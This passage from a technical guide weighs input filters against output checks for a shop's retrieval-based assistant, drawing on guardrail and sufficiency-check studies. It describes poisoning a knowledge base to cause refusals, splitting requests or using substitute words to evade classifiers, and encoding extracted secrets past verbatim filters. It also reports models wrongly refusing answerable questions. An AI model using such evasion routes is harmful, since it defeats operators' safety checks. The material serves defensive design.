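An attacker may also want the assistant to stop answering. In RAGOrigin's tests, the four attacks that cause refusals worked on 69% to 100% of the targeted questions when there was no defence. The output filter gives an attacker another way to do this, because false positives can block good replies. Suppose someone plants a page that contradicts the shop's 30-day rule. One page now supports the correct answer and another contradicts it. Under the TRIVIA+ guidelines "contradicted" takes precedence, so the filter would flag every correct reply about the return period. Giri and colleagues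 observed a related effect, in which a question about an unaltered document looked suspicious because the search had also fetched an altered one.

If a fifth of the shop's 10,000 replies concern the return period and the filter flags them all, flags rise from 1,065 to about 2,850. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 143 hours instead of 53, and real violations would wait in the same queue. To prevent this, the shop should never let an unapproved page count as evidence against an approved one. It should also group flags by the passage they cite, so that staff can see when nearly 2,000 of them point to one new page and know where to look.

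## Output checks compared with input filters

An input filter gets the first chance to stop a page that an attacker plants in the knowledge base, because the page reaches the prompt before the model responds. Some honest errors can also be predicted from the prompt. If a customer asks how fast refunds arrive and the search finds only the shop's three rules, none of which covers timing, a careful reader could predict an unsupported answer. Other errors appear only in the output. Nobody could have predicted from the question about the kettle and the gift card, together with the right rules, that the assistant would promise a refund within 48 hours.

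### What each side can see

Only an output filter has access to the model's answer, and most of its other differences from an input filter follow from this. An input filter has the question and the evidence, which an output filter can also use if the operator provides them.

| | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The message, the conversation so far and the retrieved text | The response, plus the prompt if the operator supplies it |
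| Has to guess | What the model will write | What the user meant, if it reads the response alone |
| Delay | Before the first word | After each sentence or the whole response |
| Computing cost | Partly pays for itself, because a blocked request needs no response | Comes on top of the cost of the response |
| Typical false positive | A harmless question with alarming words, or one whose answer is in the documents in other words | A correct claim in unfamiliar wording, or a harmless phrase that looks bad out of context |
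| Possible remedies | Search again, ask the customer for details, decline | Delete, correct, regenerate, block |

Some components belong to both sides. HaluGate's gate, for instance, reads only the request but decides whether the output check will run.

### Delay and computing cost

Suppose an input check takes i seconds, the model takes g seconds to respond, an output check takes o seconds, and the input check stops a share q of all requests. With both filters, the average time per request is

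i + (1 − q)(g + o).

With the output filter alone, each request takes g + o, where g is the time to generate a reply and o the time to check it. Adding an input check that takes time i and blocks a share q of requests saves time on average if i is less than q(g + o). If the shop's replies take six seconds to generate and half a second to check, an input check of 0.04 seconds saves time once it blocks more than 0.6% of requests. The *SoK* survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules) lists this saving as an advantage of checking early. However, the formula also counts the time saved by blocking legitimate questions.

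The operator can also run the input check while the model is writing. The check then adds no delay if it finishes before the first sentence does, but blocking the input saves less computing because the model has already generated some text.

An output check can be faster than an input check. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which language models compare each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and attack strategies, then compare the response with a store of typical jailbroken responses. The input check took 6.8 seconds on average and the output check took 3.6. A request cost about $0.006 if the input check stopped it and $0.009 if it went through both. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) describes a simpler system for RAG applications, in which screening the retrieved text took 23 milliseconds and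 checking the response took 45. Speed differed far more between the two systems than between the input and output checks within either, so an operator should look at how a check works before judging its speed by its position.

### Checking whether the evidence suffices

For unsupported claims, the input-side counterpart of a claim checker is a sufficiency check, which tests whether the question and the retrieved context contain enough information for an answer. Getting search results doesn't establish this, because the search always returns the closest passages it has, even if they help very little.

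Telling a model to decline when the evidence falls short is simpler than filtering, but models often answer anyway. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested this instruction on 12 open models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without, and was told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions without sufficient evidence and refused up to 29.7% of those with it.

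Increasing model size helped less than one might expect and mostly changed the balance between two errors. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases and refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones, while Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% and refused 11.7%. The test included no frontier model, so the rates for the best current assistants may be much lower.

Giving a model partial evidence may be worse than giving it none. *Sufficient Context*, a 2025 study by Hailey Joren and colleagues cited by Chen, Hua and Xiao, found that the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Relevant but insufficient passages seem to encourage a model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined.

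#### How the RINSE scorer works

Chen, Hua and Xiao built a sufficiency check called RINSE, which combines three scores. These scores can be tried on the question "How long do refunds take?" and the shop's three rules.

- **Coverage.** RINSE cuts the question into short overlapping fragments and looks for a match for each one in the passages. The refund rule matches "refunds", but no rule matches the part about how long they take.
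- **Answer span.** A small question-answering model looks for a stretch of text that it prefers to the option "no answer". Here it might wrongly pick "30 days", which is a duration but applies to returns.
- **Joint reading.** A model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question and the five most relevant passages together, without writing anything. RINSE measures whether the model's internal activations lie closer to those for sufficient or insufficient evidence in the training data.

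The total for a question q and a set of passages E is

s(q, E) = Σ (h_r − c_r − μ_r) ÷ σ_r,

summed over the three scores. Here h_r is the raw score, c_r corrects for the number of passages, and μ_r and σ_r are the average and standard deviation of the corrected score in training. This puts the three on the same scale and gives them equal weight.

The team tested RINSE on pairs of versions of the same example, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and measured the fraction of pairs in which the version with sufficient evidence scored higher. Guessing would give 0.5. RINSE averaged 0.837 over six datasets, from 0.684 on the hardest to 0.973 on the easiest. The best of ten earlier methods averaged 0.746. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model that the team asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, averaged 0.784. RINSE typically took 36.5 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of cases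 took 603 milliseconds or more.

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less secure than these averages suggest. GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no, so it gave the same answer for both sides in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset, and each tie counted as half a success. A graded score from the same model might well do better. On the IIRC dataset, counting the passages scored 0.891, because sufficient sets tended to differ in size from insufficient ones. Among pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE fell from 0.926 to 0.773, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.774. The two were also close on passages from real search systems, at 0.813 and 0.800.

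Shortcuts like passage count matter when building a sufficiency test. On the SQuAD 2.0 dataset, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, at 0.993. The same measure scored only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself. To test its check, the shop should therefore take a question it can answer and remove the one rule that answers it, or ask something about refunds that the rules leave out, rather than pair returns rules with questions about leaking kettles.

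#### Using the score as a gate

Ranking two sets of passages for the same question is easier than choosing one threshold for all questions. When the team used RINSE to decide whether to call the 12 models at all, the average share of insufficient cases that received an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases that received one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. Using RINSE this way cut generation time by 13.3%.

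Half the questions in that test lacked sufficient evidence. If only 10% of the shop's 10,000 questions lack it, and the gate changes the answer rates by the same amounts, the gate would prevent 125 answers to questions without sufficient evidence. It would also prevent 702 answers to questions with sufficient evidence, more than five times as many.

A low score should therefore trigger a second search, with different wording or more passages, before the system refuses to answer. After a false positive, the customer then waits a fraction of a second longer instead of getting no answer. The best reason to check on the input side is probably that the system can fix the search before the model writes anything. An output filter can also trigger another search, but only after the operator has paid for a response and discarded it.

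### Why sufficient evidence does not guarantee a supported response

A sufficiency check and a claim checker measure different things, and all four combinations of their results can occur at the shop.

| | Supported response | Unsupported response |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence | "You cannot return gift cards." | "You can return gift cards too." |
| Insufficient evidence | "I can't find a refund time in our policies." | "Refunds take 48 hours." |

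A perfect sufficiency check would flag the whole bottom row, including the honest reply. A perfect claim checker would flag the right-hand column.

A response falls in the upper right cell if the model misreads the passages or adds something nobody asked about. The 48-hour promise was such an addition. The three rules fully answered the customer's question, so a sufficiency check would have correctly passed the prompt.

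Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, passages that contained the answer. The models' answers exactly matched the expected one in only 53.3% to 72.8% of cases. This shows that a model can fail to reproduce an answer given in the passage. The figures don't measure how often the models made unsupported claims, because exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently and tests for correctness rather than support.

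When Setiawan removed every passage with the answer and told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered 1% of the questions or fewer. This is far below the 40.0% to 99.3% in the study by Chen, Hua and Xiao, probably because many of the insufficient cases in that study still contained some of the useful evidence, while Setiawan removed all of it. Setiawan's models also had to mark every response "answer" or "abstain", which may have made them consider the choice. If this is right, models usually abstain when a search finds nothing useful but often answer when it finds only part of what they need, such as two of three required rules.

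Evidence can also be sufficient to answer a question but wrong. Setiawan changed a name or number in one passage so that it supported a false answer, then placed that passage among four that contained no answer. Under the same instruction to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. A sufficiency check would pass such a prompt because the context contains an answer. A claim checker that uses the same passages would pass the response, as it would with a poisoned knowledge base. Having the models abstain whenever the answer conflicted with their memory cut the share of these questions they answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the share they answered with good evidence from 79.3% to 33.4%. A shop would gain even less from this because the model has no reliable memory of the shop's policies.

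Questions with several parts cause false positives in input filters. If a customer asks whether she can return a kettle and how soon she will get her money back, and the store's rules cover only the first part, a filter that declines the whole question withholds a correct answer about the return. It would be better to tell the model which part lacks evidence and let it answer the rest, with a claim checker checking the output in case the model answers both parts anyway.

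### What a prompt reveals about style

No comparable study tests how well prompts predict the style of the response, so this part of the comparison relies on reasoning about cases. An input filter can detect a reason in the prompt for the style to change, but it cannot determine whether the model will change it.

An input filter could have recognised the request that made DPD's chatbot swear. It can also estimate risk from the customer's language, whether she is reporting a problem or asking for instructions, whether she wants a shorter answer, and the length of the conversation. Ding and colleagues found that replies drift as conversations grow longer.

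The reply that calls the customer "genius" is hard to predict from the input, because it answers an ordinary question about a kettle. Gradual drift after a model update is even harder to predict. Customers ask the same questions before and after the update, so a filter that checks only their messages would detect no change. To detect either fault, the operator has to measure the responses.

Input filters for style also tend to apply the assistant's style rules to the customer's words. A customer may paste an abusive message from a courier and ask for help, and a list of banned words would block her request when she needs a polite reply. Checking the input is more useful for choosing the style profile than for blocking messages. For example, an input check can identify the message as a complaint in German, so that the output filter compares the reply with approved German replies to complaints.

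Ramakrishnan and Balaji's response check compares a response's length and sentiment with an expected profile, which is close to a measure of style. They tested it on models from 2023 and give no separate results for length or sentiment. Their screening of retrieved text flagged 8.2% of harmless contexts when used alone. Many of these were technical documents that contained commands, so the screening also confused mentioning an instruction with giving one.

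### Side-by-side tests on harmful requests

Most direct comparisons of input filters and output checks come from research on harmful requests. The problem there is often in the request itself, which gives input filters an advantage they do not have with unsupported claims. These comparisons show how the two kinds of check interact, but their error rates do not carry over to checks for unsupported claims or style drift.

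#### Jev as an input gate and as an output reviewer

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tests the decision model Jev on both the input and the output of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test used 720 prompts that existing benchmarks label as harmful and 250 harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?"

The simple version blocked a prompt if Jev gave it a harm probability of at least 0.5. The tiered version blocked prompts at 0.9 or above and passed those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model wrote a response and Jev checked it without seeing the prompt. The table also includes two variants the researchers reconstructed from the same stored responses.

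| System | Harmful-labelled prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input gate, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered, with output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, without output review | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| Input gate, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |

With its threshold raised to 0.765, the simple gate refuses 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered version, and stops more of the harmful ones. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned all the tiered thresholds as well, the tiered version moved slightly ahead, at 3.9% against 4.6%, but they had chosen these thresholds using the same prompts they tested on. In a separate trial with new prompts, the two systems performed identically, and the best tiered settings no longer used the output review.

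The output review examined 79 responses and blocked 13, including six to harmless prompts. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 requests were harmful, the review would stop about one more harmful request and refuse about 238 more harmless ones, which looks like a poor trade-off. Ordinary requests contain far fewer alarming words than these test prompts, so the review would refuse far fewer of them in practice, though the ratio of harmless requests refused to harmful ones stopped might still be unfavourable.

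The measure favours the input gate because it counts any answer to a harmful-labelled prompt as a failure, even if the answer is harmless. An output filter therefore gets no credit for recognising a safe answer to such a prompt. For example, the response to "Where can I find people to shoot?" received a harm probability of only 0.01, so the tiered system delivered it, and the test scored that as an error. One of the researchers read 40 answers that the unfiltered model had given to harmful-labelled prompts and found that six were safe.

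#### Checking an instruction or the plan made from it

In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same safety classifiers at different points in a simulated household robot. A language model turns each instruction into a plan, which is a list of actions, so a filter can read either the instruction or the plan. The plan corresponds to a chatbot's response before the user sees it.

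Given only text, the classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly blocked 2.68% of safe instructions when it read the instruction and 21.67% when it read the plan. With a different planning model, the rates were 2.68% and 18.39%. A second classifier, EMBGuard, also raised more false alarms on plans. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because detailed plans contain verbs that look risky out of context. A filter could make the same mistake with a shop's instructions for descaling a kettle, since "pour in the acid and bring it to the boil" sounds more dangerous than the question that prompted it.

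Checking the plan did not catch more attacks than checking the instruction. Llama Guard let through an average of 40.0% of attacks when it checked the instruction and 44.4% when it checked the plan. Checking the plan also stopped attacks later, after 30% to 88% of the time of an unfiltered run, compared with 2% to 6% for the instruction. However, a check's position does not determine its error rate. A rule-based filter that examined each action just before the robot carried it out blocked 3.36% of safe instructions, while another at the same point blocked 91%.

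#### How much a second check adds

Two filters can catch more than either one alone only if they make different mistakes. Chang and colleagues selected jailbreak prompts that had produced unsafe responses, then measured how many the input check missed and how many of those the output check caught.

| System | Missed at input | Share of misses caught at output | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
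| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

The output checks added very little. Many of the unsafe responses were detectable, since AutoDefense, a system that works only on responses, caught 47.3% of them. The input and output checks in one product probably share training data and methods, and an attack that fools one tends to fool the other.

GuardrailAgent makes good use of the few attacks it catches late. When the output check stops an attack that the input check missed, the system adds the prompt to its store of known attacks. With the store initially empty, this feedback alone raised the input check's detection rate from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. Most of the attacks reused fixed templates, which made them easy to learn, and gains were small for attacks that reword each prompt. The shop could similarly use flagged responses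 to find questions on which its search regularly fails.

### Reading the question and the response together

Anthropic first protected its models with two separate classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company replaced them because each classifier checked only half of an exchange, and attackers could make each half look harmless by itself. They could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces within the prompt, or persuade the model to answer in substitute words whose meaning was clear only from the prompt.

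The replacement is an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt and then the response as the model writes it, evaluating each part of the response in the context of the prompt. The team had people attack this system and three others to find methods that would work on most of a set of dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost of the filter | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
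|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Reading the whole exchange roughly halved breaches and refusals. The breach rates rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the differences among the last three systems could easily be due to chance. The refusal rates are more reliable because they come from live traffic. Since nearly all of that traffic is harmless, they also set an upper limit on the false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its original classifiers in 2025. The improvement is much smaller when compared with the 0.073% for the separate classifiers in the table.

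The final system uses little compute because a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, screens all traffic and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger model. An operator that rents a closed model cannot build such a probe, but it can still run a fast check before a slow one, as long as the fast check rarely misses anything.

A claim checker should read the user's question as well as the assistant's reply. If a customer asks "Can I return a gift card?" and the assistant replies "Yes, within 30 days", the checker can't tell from the reply alone that it contradicts the rules on gift cards.

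### Why a list of secrets is easier to check

The most impressive result for an output filter comes from Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, such as an access token, into a model's standing instructions. A second model then tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from each response.

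A defence that screened prompts with fixed patterns and a language model gave way in round 39. Defences that relied on instructions to the model lasted between 49 and 277 rounds. An output filter that blocked any response containing text from the standing instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. (The paper gives this total for six runs of 5,000, which would be 30,000. It fits the three runs of the output filter alone.)

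Part of this result follows from how the team measured leaks. The scorer searched responses for the secrets and for verbatim text from the instructions, and the filter blocked verbatim text from the same instructions. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have passed the response and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also report no false-positive rate. A filter that blocks any phrase from the instructions might stop a reply that happens to repeat "within 30 days of delivery".

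Even so, the filter's task was much easier than a claim checker's. The operator knows all three secrets in advance and can compare every response with them. A long random token almost never appears by accident, so a match is almost certainly a leak, and a text comparison will flag it whatever the prompt says. An input filter has no such list, because attackers can ask for a secret in countless ways.

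No list can cover every unsupported claim. The assistant might promise a refund in 48 hours, in two days, by Thursday or "before you know it", so the filter has to check whether the documents support each new sentence. A list of supported sentences would not work either, because even three rules imply endlessly many sentences, and blocking everything outside the list would stop nearly every correct reply.

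Disguise matters less for false promises than for secrets. An attacker can decode an encoded token, but an encoded refund promise would not mislead an ordinary customer. The problem for claims is rewording, which models do constantly even without an attacker.

Some claims, such as product codes and prices, can be checked against a list by exact lookup. The shop could also have the application insert refund times and deadlines from approved text, so that the model never writes them. An exact check can then block any other duration in a sentence about refunds, if a program can reliably identify such sentences.

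### Choosing where to check

An operator can base the choice on its own violations, which the shadow test has already collected.

1. **Find out which faults were foreseeable.** Give a reviewer the prompt and retrieved context for each violation, without the response, and ask what could go wrong. Mix in prompts that led to acceptable responses, because a reviewer who knows that every case went wrong will find warning signs everywhere.
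2. **Where evidence was missing, start with the search.** Add the missing page or improve the retrieval. If gaps remain, put a sufficiency check before the model and let a low score trigger another search.
3. **Where the evidence was there, check the output.** This covers invented additions, overlooked exceptions and insults in reply to ordinary questions. An input filter cannot distinguish these prompts from the ones that went well.
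4. **Where the request caused the fault, check the input.** Requests to swear or write poems belong here, as do instructions hidden in retrieved text. Keep an output check as well if a single success would do serious harm.
5. **Where a list defines the fault, use exact comparison on the output.** It costs almost nothing and can run on every response.
6. **Compare the options at the same false-positive rate.** The tiered version of Jev looked attractive until the researchers adjusted the simple gate to refuse equally many harmless prompts. Choose thresholds on one set of conversations and compare the systems on another.

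A second filter is worth adding if

(extra violations caught) × C_FN > (extra false positives) × C_FP + running cost,

where C_FN and C_FP are again the costs of a miss and a false positive. The shop's output filter misses 100 violations in 10,000 responses. Suppose an added filter would wrongly stop 300 more good replies, at $2 each. If it caught 40 of the 100 misses, at $38 each, it would save $1,520 for $600. If it caught only 15.9% of them, as GuardrailAgent's output check did with the attacks its input check had missed, it would save about $604 and barely break even before running costs. It therefore pays to combine checks that work in different ways, such as a sufficiency check and a claim checker, and not to run the same judge twice.

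The two can also work together without the input check blocking anything. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 questions lack sufficient evidence, and 300 of the 500 violations occur among the replies to them. If the claim checker still flags 80% of violations and 7% of acceptable replies, its flags differ greatly in quality between the two groups:

| Evidence | Replies | Violations | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
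|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 49 | 83% |
| Sufficient | 9,000 | 200 | 160 | 616 | 21% |

The totals are still 400 correct and 665 wrong flags, but the shop can now automatically search again and regenerate the 289 replies in the top row, and save its reviewers for the 776 in the bottom row. The example assumes a perfect sufficiency check. With a real one, the precision of the two rows would be closer, and the shop can measure the difference by recording the sufficiency score with every flag during the shadow test.
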